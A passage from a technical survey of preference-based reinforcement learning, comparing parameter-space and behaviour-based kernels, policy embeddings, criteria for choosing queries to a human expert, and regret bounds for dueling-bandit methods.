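The argument is about how policies depend on their parameters, so it is much weaker when a designer has chosen the parameters to describe the motion, as in the exoskeleton experiments. The same is often true of controller gains. *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tuned a robot controller to follow a set path, using an additive Gaussian process over the controller's parameters, which adds together functions of a few parameters each. The tracking reward rose from −62.7 to −35.9, an improvement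 of 43 per cent. The method used a numerical reward, which carries more information than a comparison, but its kernel was based on the same assumption that nearby parameters perform similarly.

Whether that assumption holds depends on the environment, the length of the run and the number of parameters. Suppose a small change in a gain shifts the robot's position slightly, and every later step multiplies the shift by 1.01. After 2,000 steps, the shift would be about 440 million times larger, though realistically the robot would have taken a different route long before then. If every step multiplies the shift by 0.99 instead, it fades away. A controller that corrects errors therefore tends to make behaviour change gradually with the parameters, while obstacles tend to make it change abruptly. Behaviour can change abruptly even with few parameters. In the crash experiments, changing just two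 timings could turn the quadcopter's flip into a crash.

*Augmented Bayesian Policy Search* (2024) states the smoothness condition explicitly and proves a bound on how much a change to a deterministic policy can affect its expected return. The bound assumes the environment is Lipschitz, which roughly means that small differences in state and action lead to proportionately small differences in what follows. The method also adds an estimate of each action's long-term value to the Gaussian process, so it doesn't generalise from parameter distance alone. It achieved the best results of any Bayesian optimisation method on a set of simulated walking tasks, but those tests used only linear policies and numerical rewards. They don't show whether the method would work for the maze robot, which has a neural network policy and moves among obstacles.

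Randomness in the policy can also remove the jumps. In RiverSwim, let θᵢ be the probability of going right in state i. The probability of reaching state 10 without ever turning back is then

θ₁ · θ₂ · … · θ₉,

which changes smoothly with every parameter. The APRIL paper notes that policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, rely on this kind of smoothness for their guarantees. But a smooth function can still be uninformative. If every θᵢ is 0.5, the product is 0.002, and raising θ₁ to 0.6 makes it only 0.0023. The expert would almost never see the difference.

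### Replacing the distance between parameters

A Gaussian process doesn't have to use the distance between parameter vectors. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the search over θ but replaced the kernel with one that compares behaviour. They define a policy's behaviour as its distribution over trajectories, P_θ, and measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

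KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ln(P(τ) / Q(τ))], with τ drawn from P.

This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as runs that are common under P become rare under Q. Because it depends on which distribution comes first, Wilson and colleagues combine both directions:

D(θ, θ′) = √KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ′) + √KL(P_θ′ ‖ P_θ)

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−α · D(θ, θ′)).

The setting α controls how quickly the kernel falls, and was 1 in all their experiments. The choice of D rests on a theorem. If no run earns more than U_max, then

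|J(θ) − J(θ′)| ≤ √2 · U_max · D(θ, θ′).

Policies with nearly the same distribution over runs must therefore have nearly the same average utility. Similar parameters do not guarantee this without further assumptions. The proof requires only that each whole run have a bounded reward, not that the reward be divided into steps, so it also covers the expert who likes variety. A preference model could use the same kernel, although Wilson and colleagues tested it only with numerical rewards.

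The bound is loose. If utilities lie between 0 and U_max, two averages can't differ by more than U_max anyway, so the theorem adds nothing once D exceeds about 0.71. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel can exaggerate differences between policies and make the search explore too much.

Computing D doesn't require a model of the dynamics. The probability of a trajectory includes the same transition probabilities under both policies, so these cancel:

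ln(P_θ(τ) / P_θ′(τ)) = Σₜ ln(π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_θ′(aₜ | sₜ)).

Only the states the policies visit contribute to the sum. Suppose two policies agree everywhere except in one state, where one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other goes right with probability 0.9. If every run passes through that state once, D is 2.65 and the kernel is 0.07. If only one run in a hundred does, D is 0.27 and the kernel is 0.77. A kernel on the parameters would give the same value in both cases.

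### Where the behaviour-based kernel worked and where it failed

Wilson and colleagues compared this kernel with the usual squared-exponential one on five simulated tasks. The benefit was clearest on the mountain car task, which had 16 policy parameters. The parameter-based search kept choosing policies that its kernel treated as unrelated but that produced similar sequences of actions, and the behaviour-based search avoided this repetition. On a three-joint arm with 12 parameters, the behaviour-based search ruled out much of the policy space as redundant and settled on an optimal policy almost immediately. It also did better than the parameter-based search at balancing a pole on a cart.

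The advantage was smaller on the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing its foot above a set height. Small changes in its 12 policy parameters led to very different sequences of actions, the abruptness that Akrour and colleagues describe. The behaviour-based kernel captures those differences but doesn't reduce the number of distinct behaviours, so the search still has to try many of them before it finds a good one.

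On the bicycle, with 100 parameters, neither kernel produced any improvement in 300 runs. Steering right, left, right, left keeps a bicycle upright in much the same way as left, right, left, right. But the two sequences differ at every step, so the kernel treats the policies as very different. A histogram of the share of time spent on each action would handle this pair better, because it ignores order and both policies steer each way about half the time. Wilson and colleagues found a balancing policy with another method, which simulated candidate policies using a rough learned model of the dynamics and corrected the model's errors with a Gaussian process.

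The kernel also requires policies that choose actions partly at random. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state they visit, one gives zero probability to a run of the other and the divergence is infinite. The maze robot's policy was deterministic, so using this kernel would have required adding noise to the motor commands.

### Compressing weights into a description of behaviour

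A policy embedding is a short vector that represents a policy. Ideally, similar policies have embeddings that are close together. The 2011 histogram is an early example. Newer methods learn the embedding from data, and some do so without running every candidate policy.

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, compare deterministic networks by the actions they choose in a sample of M states:

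D(θ, θ′) = √(Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − π_θ′(sᵢ)‖²), summed over the M states.

They generated between 10,000 and 100,000 random policies and kept those that differed most from their nearest neighbours. They then trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an input into a short code z and the second reconstructs the input from z. Their autoencoder only has to output weights that produce the same actions as the original policy, rather than the original weights, so two reordered copies of a network can share a code. This stage uses no rewards or preferences.

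In the most extreme case, the autoencoder compressed a policy's 121,801 weights into a single number. On the standard mountain-car task, policies reconstructed from that number performed as well as the best in the training set. On a task that rewarded the car for staying high on the hill, they reached between 39 and 78 per cent of the best performance, depending on the training set. Simulated robots with more varied behaviour needed more numbers. For a running robot's front flip, reconstructed policies averaged 54 per cent of the best training performance with 5 numbers and 120 per cent with 16, so some did better than any policy in the training set.

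Tenedini and colleagues then searched for good policies by changing z instead of the weights. On seven of eight tasks, this was faster than every standard method they tried, although it did not always reach the optimum. It failed on the task of staying high because few policies in the training set stayed high, and an embedding can only help a search find behaviour that it represents.

They suggest that methods taking policy parameters as input could use z instead. A Gaussian process over preferences is one such method, and its kernel would not collapse with a code of 3 or 5 numbers as it does with 121 weights. The experiments used rewards, so it is unknown how many answers this would save.

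Comparing actions removes the redundancy inside the network, but not the redundancy in the environment, where different actions can lead to similar runs. In RiverSwim, the parameter vector is itself the list of actions in all ten states, so the two policies that stay at the start would still be far apart, and the best policy would still be next to one of the worst. Tenedini and colleagues recognise this problem, but chose to measure distance between actions because comparing runs would take far more interaction with the environment. The choice of states also matters, because a state that no policy visits affects the distance as much as one that every policy passes through.

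*Lever* (2026), a method for choosing among existing policies, embeds each policy using the consequences of its behaviour. Starting from each of a fixed set of reference states, it estimates the features the policy will accumulate, known as successor features, and combines the estimates into a vector Ψ. A learned function f(Ψ) then predicts the policy's return. If f is linear, this amounts to the additive models described earlier. A nonlinear f can also represent preferences for particular combinations of features. The estimates come from stored data, so a policy whose typical behaviour is missing from the data gets an unreliable embedding.

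A model can predict actions accurately without producing a good embedding. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell from an embedding which policy had produced the data, even in states unfamiliar to the policy. On artificial policies, embeddings obtained by fitting a function from states to actions did best. Models that predicted actions from recent history could reach low error through shortcuts without separating the policies. Players were hard to tell apart in online chess because they repeat the same openings and many moves are nearly equivalent.

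For preference learning, the embedding, or a function fitted to it, must treat policies alike when the expert likes them equally. This holds even when the policies are easy to tell apart, such as two that pass an obstacle on different sides. Training an embedding without preferences can't determine which differences matter to the expert.

### The cost of describing a new candidate

A kernel on θ needs only a candidate's parameter vector. Most alternatives need some record of what the candidate does, and they differ in how they get it.

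| Representation | New runs per candidate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | none | parameters that affect behaviour smoothly |
| Histogram, Akrour and colleagues | at least one | time on the robot or in a simulator |
| Behaviour-based kernel, Wilson and colleagues | none | recorded runs of similar, partly random policies |
| Actions in sampled states, Tenedini and colleagues | none | representative states and thousands of generated policies |
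| Successor features, *Lever* | none | stored data that cover the candidate's behaviour |

The behaviour-based kernel avoids new runs by reweighting old ones. To compare an untried policy with one that has already run, the software multiplies each recorded run's contribution by the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Over long runs this ratio becomes extreme. If the new policy gives each recorded action 1 per cent less probability, a run of 2,000 steps receives a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Wilson and colleagues accept that the estimates can vary widely but found that the errors did no harm in their tests. The computation also grows with the length of the runs, and the software repeats it for every candidate the optimiser considers.

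Akrour and colleagues weigh a similar drawback in the 2012 method that infers the expert's target policy. That method can draw a promising policy directly from its distribution over parameters, but it has to simulate many runs after each new answer. Updating a utility function over trajectories requires no new runs, though the search that follows does.

Simulated runs are easy to repeat, but a physical robot rarely produces the same trajectory twice, even from the same starting point. Akrour and colleagues point out that if the software chooses a query from a pool of trajectories, it needs a recording of each one, because the robot may be unable to reproduce the chosen trajectory for the expert.

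## How is the next query chosen in each space?

After the expert has answered a few queries, many utility functions still fit the answers. A Gaussian process over policy parameters and a distribution over utility weights both represent this uncertainty, and an acquisition criterion uses it to choose the next query. In parameter space, the criterion returns a parameter vector that the robot can run immediately. In state-action space, the uncertainty is about what the expert values, so the software also has to find a policy that produces an informative trajectory.

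### Choosing a parameter vector

Expected improvement scores a policy by how much it might gain over the best one so far:

EI(θ) = E[max(0, f(θ) − f_best)].

Suppose the best policy so far has a utility of 1. Policy A has an estimated utility of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and policy B has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is 0.008 for A and 0.198 for B, so the robot runs B. B is probably worse than the best policy so far, but its estimate is uncertain enough that it could be much better.

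Thompson sampling draws one complete utility function from the posterior and runs the policy that maximises it. Two draws give a pair to compare. If the estimates in the example are independent, the method picks the current best 58 per cent of the time, B 31 per cent and A 11 per cent.

Both methods come from problems where each trial returns a number, and expected improvement can fail when the expert only compares. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies a common version that chooses both policies in a pair by their joint improvement. Once a good policy has won many comparisons, its utility is almost certain, so this version tends to leave it out of later pairs. Measuring the same policy again teaches little when trials return numerical scores, but when the expert only compares, the main way to find out whether a new policy is better is to compare it with the best one. The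 paper proves that on some problems this version never converges to the optimum.

### The expected utility of selection

A different criterion starts from what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose it can ask one more question and will then keep whichever of the two runs the expert prefers. An error-free expert picks the run with the higher utility. If the new run wins with probability p, the expected utility of the run that the agent keeps is

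p · E[U(new) | new wins] + (1 − p) · E[U(best) | best wins] = E[max(U(new), U(best))].

This is the expected utility of selection (EUS). Viappiani and Boutilier developed it for recommender systems, and it works in either space, with f(θ) or U(τ) as the utility.

For example, suppose a run is described by the time it spends in two situations, and the expert's weights are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The best run so far, (0.5, 0.5), is worth 0.5 under either. A candidate (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.6 under the first weights and 0.4 under the second, so the agent would keep a run worth 0.6 or 0.5, an average of 0.55. A candidate (1, 0) is worth 1 or 0, so the agent would keep a run worth 1 or 0.5, an average of 0.75. Both candidates split the beliefs evenly, since each beats the best run under one of the two weight vectors. But the second has a higher average because it is worth much more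 when it wins, and the agent still has the best run when it loses.

The calculation assumes that the agent must keep one of the two runs it showed. But an error-free answer about either candidate would reveal the weights, and the agent could then look for the best run of all. Astudillo and colleagues show that the assumption doesn't change which pair is best if the software chooses both options in the pair. V, the expected utility of the best option the agent could pick after hearing the answer, is at least as high as EUS for the same pair, because the agent can always keep the winner. For any pair, the agent would pick some option after each of the two possible answers. Showing those two options instead gives an EUS at least as high as the original pair's V. The pair with the highest EUS therefore also has the highest V.

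*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proved this for pairs, and Astudillo and colleagues extended it to larger sets of options. If the expert's answers have logistic noise of level λ, the V of the chosen pair is at most 0.28λ below the best V possible with error-free answers. In simulations with up to 150 noisy comparisons, the criterion outperformed its competitors on all but one test problem. Letting the simulated user pick the best of four options sped up learning further.

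On a physical robot, asking the user to compare two new policies takes two runs per answer. Menn and colleagues compared this approach with queries that pair one new policy with either the previous policy or the best so far. These queries need only one new run if the user remembers the earlier policy's run.

### APRIL

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's APRIL applied the expected utility of selection to robot behaviour in 2012. Like the 2011 maze work, it searches the parametric space of the policy network's weights but computes the utility w · ψ(τ) in the behavioural space, from the time shares ψ(τ) of each run.

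Each ranking rules out some weight vectors w. The vectors that agree with every ranking so far form the version space. A new run τ divides it into W⁺, where τ beats the best run τ*, and W⁻, where τ loses. Because the utility is linear, averaging over a region is the same as using its centre of mass:

EUS(τ) = P(W⁺) · w̄⁺ · ψ(τ) + P(W⁻) · w̄⁻ · ψ(τ*),

where w̄⁺ and w̄⁻ are the two centres of mass. The score of a policy is the average over its runs.

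These quantities are too expensive to compute exactly in a space with many dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues make two approximations.

1. They replace each centre of mass with the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. The ranking SVM estimates this centre when it is fitted to the existing rankings plus one more, either τ ≻ τ* or τ* ≻ τ. The solutions are w⁺ and w⁻.
2. They replace each probability with 1/F, where F is the value that the SVM minimises: half the squared length of w, plus a penalty for violated rankings. A large F means a narrow margin, which suggests a small region.

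The criterion becomes

AEUS(θ) = E[w⁺ · ψ(τ) / F(w⁺) + w⁻ · ψ(τ*) / F(w⁻)], with τ drawn from P_θ.

In the earlier example, suppose any weights are possible and there are no rankings yet. For the candidate (0.6, 0.4), w⁺ is (5, −5), F is 25 and the score is 0.04. For (1, 0), w⁺ is (1, −1), F is 1 and the score is 1. The scores put the candidates in the right order, but 1/F is not really a probability, since both candidates divide the weights into equal halves. Because the two factors don't have to sum to one, they also lower the score of runs that closely resemble the best one.

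Akrour and colleagues first tested the approximation on random points instead of policies. They drew a hidden weight vector and 1,000 points in 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions, and used the criterion to choose which point to compare with the best so far. Over 101 repetitions, the criterion did about as well as estimating EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. Both estimates got worse as the dimension grew, and random selection caught up. Choosing the point with the largest single coordinate worked surprisingly well early on, especially in few dimensions. This fits the example, where that rule would choose (1, 0).

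They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration, whereas APRIL received only one ranking per iteration. A program supplied the rankings in both tasks.

| | Mountain car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 37 | 397 |
| Policy's output | acceleration | drug dose, for 12 months |
| Preferred run | reaches the top soonest, or gets closest | lowest final tumour size plus toxicity |
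| Inverse reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy | after 7 iterations on average | in the second iteration |
| APRIL catches up | after about 15 iterations | after about 15 iterations |

The cancer policy has more than ten times as many parameters, but APRIL needed about the same number of rankings because its preference model took behaviour, not θ, as input. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser without a preference model, didn't catch up with APRIL on either task.

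These tests show that the whole method works with few answers, but not how much the criterion contributes, because Akrour and colleagues didn't run APRIL on the two tasks with random queries or with the exploration bonus from 2011. To use the version space, they also assume that the expert's rankings are consistent. They justify this by noting that there are far fewer rankings than behavioural features, so some weight vector will probably fit them all.

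### Where the trajectories come from

APRIL can't choose the run (1, 0) directly, so it has to generate policies, run them and score their behavior. In the cancer task, it averaged the criterion over 11 simulated runs of each candidate policy, and each run required solving two SVM problems.

A simpler approach is to choose from a pool of recorded trajectories. This avoids the search, but the pool may not contain the most informative run. The software can also choose weights first and then plan. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for these methods, describes a disagreement criterion that finds two weight vectors that are both probable but conflict. A planner then finds the best trajectory for each. This resembles how Wilson and colleagues chose queries from two sampled policies, but it adds a planning step, which Thompson sampling over utility weights also needs.

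*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tested both approaches on a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The first method picked pairs from a fixed dataset by uncertainty and diversity, and the second generated new pairs with the controller learned so far. With the first method, a controller trained on 20 selected pairs performed similarly to one trained on 280 pairs, although the 20-pair controller's peak control inputs were 10 per cent higher on average.

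The expert may also have to wait while the software chooses each query. The software can prepare a batch instead, but the highest-scoring queries are often almost identical, so the first answer makes the rest redundant. APReL therefore includes several methods that accept lower scores to make the batch more varied.

### Volume removal and information gain

If the aim is to learn the weights, a natural criterion is how many of them an answer would rule out. Volume removal multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability it gives to the answer, and measures how much total probability this removes. For a pair of runs, the expected amount is

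1 − P(first)² − P(second)²,

where P(first) and P(second) are the predicted probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the weights. This is highest when both are one half.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that showing the same trajectory twice also gives probabilities of one half, so this useless query gets the highest possible score. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck at another query before finding it. Even different trajectories can be hard to tell apart. A robot that knows only that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second might offer 4.9 and 5.1, which divides the range in half but forces the user to guess.

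Information gain instead measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. It equals

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy, the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. The first term is high when the software can't predict the answer. The second is high when the expert would be unsure even if the weights were known. A good query is therefore one whose answer is obvious to the expert but not to the software.

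The table compares the criteria on the earlier example, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). The expert follows the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities multiplied by ten to make errors fairly rare. The last pair spends half its time in a third situation, which has zero value under either weight vector.

| Runs shown | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
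| (0.5, 0.5) twice | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Information gain doesn't measure how good the runs are. The last two pairs are equally informative about the weights, but the last one shows the expert two mediocre runs. This doesn't matter in a simulator if the agent can plan a better run afterwards, but it matters more to somebody wearing an exoskeleton, who has to walk with every gait being compared.

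Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users on four robot tasks, choosing each query from 500,000 random pairs of runs. Choosing by information gain led to faster learning of the weights than choosing by volume removal on every task. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because a pair of identical runs was then no longer the best query, but information gain still did better. They also tested 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, without knowing which criterion had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same results from a user study of the same design,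 so it adds little independent support.

The criterion can also be used to decide when to stop. If each query has a cost in the same units as information, the software should stop once no query's expected information exceeds its cost. But expected information is calculated from a model of the expert's errors. If that model is wrong, the expert may find a supposedly easy question hard.

This explains why near-ties can be either useful or useless. If every plausible w predicts a tie, the answer gives no information about w. If half of them strongly favour one run and half strongly favour the other, the average prediction is also a tie, but the answer is very informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* computes a confidence interval for the utility difference in each pair, scores the interval by how far it extends past zero on its shorter side, and chooses the pair with the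 highest score. An interval from −2 to 2 scores 2, and one from −1 to 3 scores 1. One from 2 to 6 scores −2 because it lies entirely above zero, so the answer is already clear.

### Queries that can't change the policy

In parameter space, a query can be wasted because a Gaussian process may be very uncertain about a distant θ even though its policy behaves exactly like one the expert has already seen. An expert asked to compare the two policies has to guess, and the model is then fitted to the guess as if it were evidence that one policy is better. A kernel based on behaviour avoids this, as long as it assigns high similarity to policies that behave alike.

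In state-action space, different weights can lead to the same optimal policy. Suppose only three runs are possible, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and the weights are (w, 1 − w). The runs are worth w, 1 − w and 0.6, so the first is best whenever w is above 0.6. A question that distinguishes w = 0.7 from w = 0.9 provides information about the weights but can't change what the robot does in this task.

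Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore choose queries by how costly a mistake would be. Let P be the best run under weights w_P, and Q the best run under w_Q. If the robot performs P but the expert's weights are w_Q, the regret is

r(P, Q) = 1 − U_Q(P) / U_Q(Q),

where U_Q is utility under w_Q. (For tasks defined by costs, they use the ratio of the two costs.) The criterion adds r(P, Q) and r(Q, P), then multiplies the sum by the current probabilities of w_P and w_Q. In the example, w = 0.7 and w = 0.9 share an optimal run, so the score is zero. For w = 0.1 and w = 0.9, the regret is 0.89 in each direction. Because the two runs differ greatly in value, the question also tends to be easy.

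Wilde and colleagues compared this with information gain on three simulated tasks, using 200 simulated users per task and 10 queries per user. They measured how much worse the learned path was than the user's best path.

- On a driving task with four features, the methods did about equally well after 10 queries, although information gain learned the weights more accurately.
- On a driving task with more features, maximum regret brought the average error close to zero after 8 queries. Information gain still had a median error of about 5 per cent after 10.
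- A mobile robot had to cross an area with 18 zones that a user might want it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after 5 queries, while information gain still had an average error of about 15 per cent after 8. Neither method learned the weights well.

The experiments used only simulated users. On the first task, they answered correctly 94 per cent of the time with queries chosen by maximum regret, compared with 84 per cent for information gain. Maximum regret needs an optimal path for every weight vector it considers, so the software computed 200 paths in advance for each driving task. Computing these paths is harder if finding one good policy takes a long reinforcement-learning run.

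If a utility function that gets the best path right in one situation fails in another, that would be a reason to learn the weights accurately. Wilde and colleagues tested this by moving the other car in the first driving task. The path error in the original situation correlated strongly with the error in the new ones (0.92), while the weight error correlated only weakly with it (0.28). With the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because the features in that task described particular places that a new route might not pass through.

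### Keeping track of uncertainty in a neural utility

These criteria all need samples of plausible utility functions. Sampling is fairly easy when the utility has four weights, but a neural utility has thousands. A common solution is an ensemble, in which several networks learn separately from the same answers and the software asks about pairs on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017. Ensembles are usually small because training more networks takes more time.

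Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead keep a distribution over a small set of directions in the utility network's weight space. These weights determine how the network scores states and have nothing to do with the policy's θ. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the weights as

weights = A z + b,

where z has only 200 numbers and A and b stay fixed. To find A and b, the software trains the network on 8 labelled pairs and records how the weights change along the way. The last set of weights becomes b, and A contains the main directions of change.

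The software starts with a Gaussian distribution over z and updates it with an extended Kalman filter. For each answer, the filter approximates the Bradley–Terry formula by a straight line around the current estimate of z, then shifts that estimate in proportion to the prediction error, moving it further in directions where z is more uncertain. It processes each new answer without revisiting earlier ones. The covariance matrix for z has 40,000 entries, whereas one for just the 4,096 weights between the network's two hidden layers would have about 17 million. To compute information gain, the software samples 100 values of z, each of which gives a different utility network.

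The main tests covered 12 simulated tasks. Each task used 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and a program answered them with some errors. PreferenceEKF predicted new preferences better than actively queried ensembles and two other methods, and about as well as a much slower method that samples the last layer's weights. A run took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 780 minutes with the slower method. An ensemble of five networks took roughly five times as long as PreferenceEKF.

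Choosing the queries contributed little to this result. Zhou and Biyik score each method by how well it predicts preferences over the whole run. Compared with random selection, active selection raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With active selection, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so with random queries it would still beat the active ensemble by about 0.04. Its advantage therefore came more from a better representation of uncertainty than from active selection. Zhou and Biyik suggest that PreferenceEKF may start out ahead because it overfits less to the first 8 answers. Oh and colleagues also found random queries hard to beat in their work on language models.

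Active PreferenceEKF did better than its random version when it chose queries by information gain, but not when Zhou and Biyik replaced that criterion with disagreement or with the entropy of the predicted answer. In a separate test with answers from many crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers, which a single Gaussian centred on one utility function can't represent.

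## How many queries does each choice need?

The number of queries an agent needs depends mainly on how much it can learn from one answer about policies the expert has never seen. For example, in a grid world with 25 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, possible policies. A state-action model of the same task has only 125 scores.

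If the policies are unrelated, an answer about two of them reveals nothing about the rest. Finding the best of N policies then takes N − 1 comparisons, provided the expert never errs and ranks policies consistently, because every policy except the best has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser. In the grid world, that means about 3 × 10¹⁷ comparisons.

An answer that bears on every policy can rule out half of those that remain. Halving 5²⁵ policies down to one takes log₂ 5²⁵ ≈ 58.05 steps, so even a perfect series of questions needs 59 answers in the worst case. The state-action model has the same minimum because, as long as runs can start in any state, its 125 scores can make any of the 5²⁵ policies the best one, and the answers still have to identify which. A given policy is best if the action it takes in each state scores 1 and the other four score 0.

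The saving therefore comes from shared structure, and a smaller space doesn't guarantee it. A parameter-space model can have just as few unknowns as the state-action model. If we write each policy as 125 zeros and ones, one for each state-action pair, and let f be a weighted sum of them, f also has 125 weights. But this f is usually wrong, because the value of going right in one state depends on what the policy does in the next. The state-action model avoids this mistake by using the dynamics to determine which states the policy visits.

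Even a consistent order among the options reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a sorting procedure can rank K options with about K log K comparisons, because it can infer that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. For ten options, sorting takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, while choosing pairs at random takes about 198 on average to cover all 45 pairs. A ranking needs only the nine pairs of neighbours, but random selection still takes about 127 comparisons on average to cover them. Sorting requires reliable answers that arrive one at a time, so it doesn't suit labels that fallible raters supply in batches.

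### Policies as arms of a bandit

Most of the theory allows for experts who make mistakes. In a dueling bandit, the learner repeatedly picks two options, called arms, and sees which one wins a comparison with a random outcome. The simplest way to apply this to preference-based reinforcement learning is to treat each policy as an arm. If the better of two policies wins 60 per cent of comparisons, a majority vote needs about 65 answers to identify it with 95 per cent confidence. If the arms are unrelated, those answers give no information about any other policy.

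*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) uses a dueling-bandit algorithm as a subroutine and analyses how many samples the agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, note that the earlier paper's guarantee covers only certain kinds of preferences, such as those with strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The earlier cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, violates this condition if the arms are policies.

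### When policies share weights

Pacchiano and colleagues give the arms a common structure. They assume that the utility of a run is

U(τ) = w · φ(τ),

where φ(τ) is a known vector of d features that describe the whole run. Averaging the features over a policy's runs gives each policy a position in the same d-dimensional space, so all 3 × 10¹⁷ arms share d weights. The features don't have to be sums over steps, so the best policy may depend on the history of the run.

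If the dynamics are known, the algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Fit w to the answers so far with the logistic loss.
2. Drop every policy that another policy clearly beats, allowing for the uncertainty in w.
3. Among the remaining policies, choose the two whose average features differ most in the directions where w is least certain.
4. Run both and ask the expert which run is better.

The guarantee limits cumulative regret, the total utility lost during learning by running the chosen policies instead of the best one. (This is different from the regret of a clip, described earlier.) After T comparisons, cumulative regret is at most proportional to d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of states and actions does not appear in this bound. Lower bounds for similar problems also grow as d√T, so the rate is close to the best possible.

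Dividing by T shows that the average loss per comparison falls as d/√T. Reaching an average loss of ε therefore takes on the order of d²/ε² answers. Halving the acceptable loss or doubling the number of features quadruples the number of answers needed.

The constants can be large. One depends on κ, the largest value of 1/σ′, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, answers give very little information about the size of a utility difference. κ is about 150 if utility differences can reach 5, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

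When the dynamics are unknown, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states and actions, because the agent also has to learn where its actions lead. This extra learning depends on the runs, and each round supplies two runs but only one answer. The result mainly shows how much information the answers carry. Step 2 would be very hard to do on a realistic task because the number of policies that can depend on history grows faster than exponentially.

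### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm that is easier to run in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To their knowledge, it was the first preference-based reinforcement learning method with a regret guarantee. It keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the score of each state-action pair, then repeats the following steps.

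1. Draw one possible set of dynamics and one possible set of scores, and use value iteration to find the policy that would be best if both were true.
2. Do the same with new draws to get a second policy.
3. Run both policies and ask the expert which run is better.
4. Update the dynamics from the observed transitions and the scores from the answer.

Early draws vary a lot, so the agent explores. As the distributions narrow, the two policies converge on the best one.

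The score update is a linear regression. For the i-th answer, let xᵢ list how many more times the second run visited each state-action pair than the first run did. Let yᵢ be ½ if the expert preferred the second run and −½ otherwise. The estimated scores are

r̂ = (λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where λ keeps the scores small when there are few answers. For example, suppose the expert prefers a run that turned three more times and hit the wall three fewer times than the other. With λ = 1, this first answer gives turning a score of 0.079 and hitting the wall −0.079. The regression treats the chance of winning as a straight line in the utility difference instead of a logistic curve.

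With S states and A actions, the expected regret grows no faster than

S√(2AT log A)

in the long run, where T counts environment steps. The expert gives one answer for every two runs. The number of policies affects the proof only through its logarithm. A policy here can choose a different action at each of the h time steps, so there are A^(Sh) deterministic policies, but the logarithm of that number is only Sh log A.

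This formula is a poor guide to how many answers a user would have to give. In the grid world, it gives a bound of about 100√T. In the proof's units, the utilities of two runs differ by at most ½, so with runs of 300 steps even the worst possible agent would lose at most T/600. The bound falls below that only after about 3.6 billion steps, or 6 million answers. When the agent has to learn the dynamics, the guarantee is also only asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the loss at any particular T.

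The algorithm learned far faster than this in simulation. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on a six-state version of RiverSwim, on random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, and on the mountain car task with its states divided into 100 cells. It clearly outperformed an older preference method and was competitive with a similar algorithm that saw the numerical reward at every step. In RiverSwim, most versions did better with a moderately noisy expert than with a nearly error-free one, because the task has a small reward that is easy to find and consistent answers made it harder for the algorithm to move on from that reward.

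### Counting answers and runs separately

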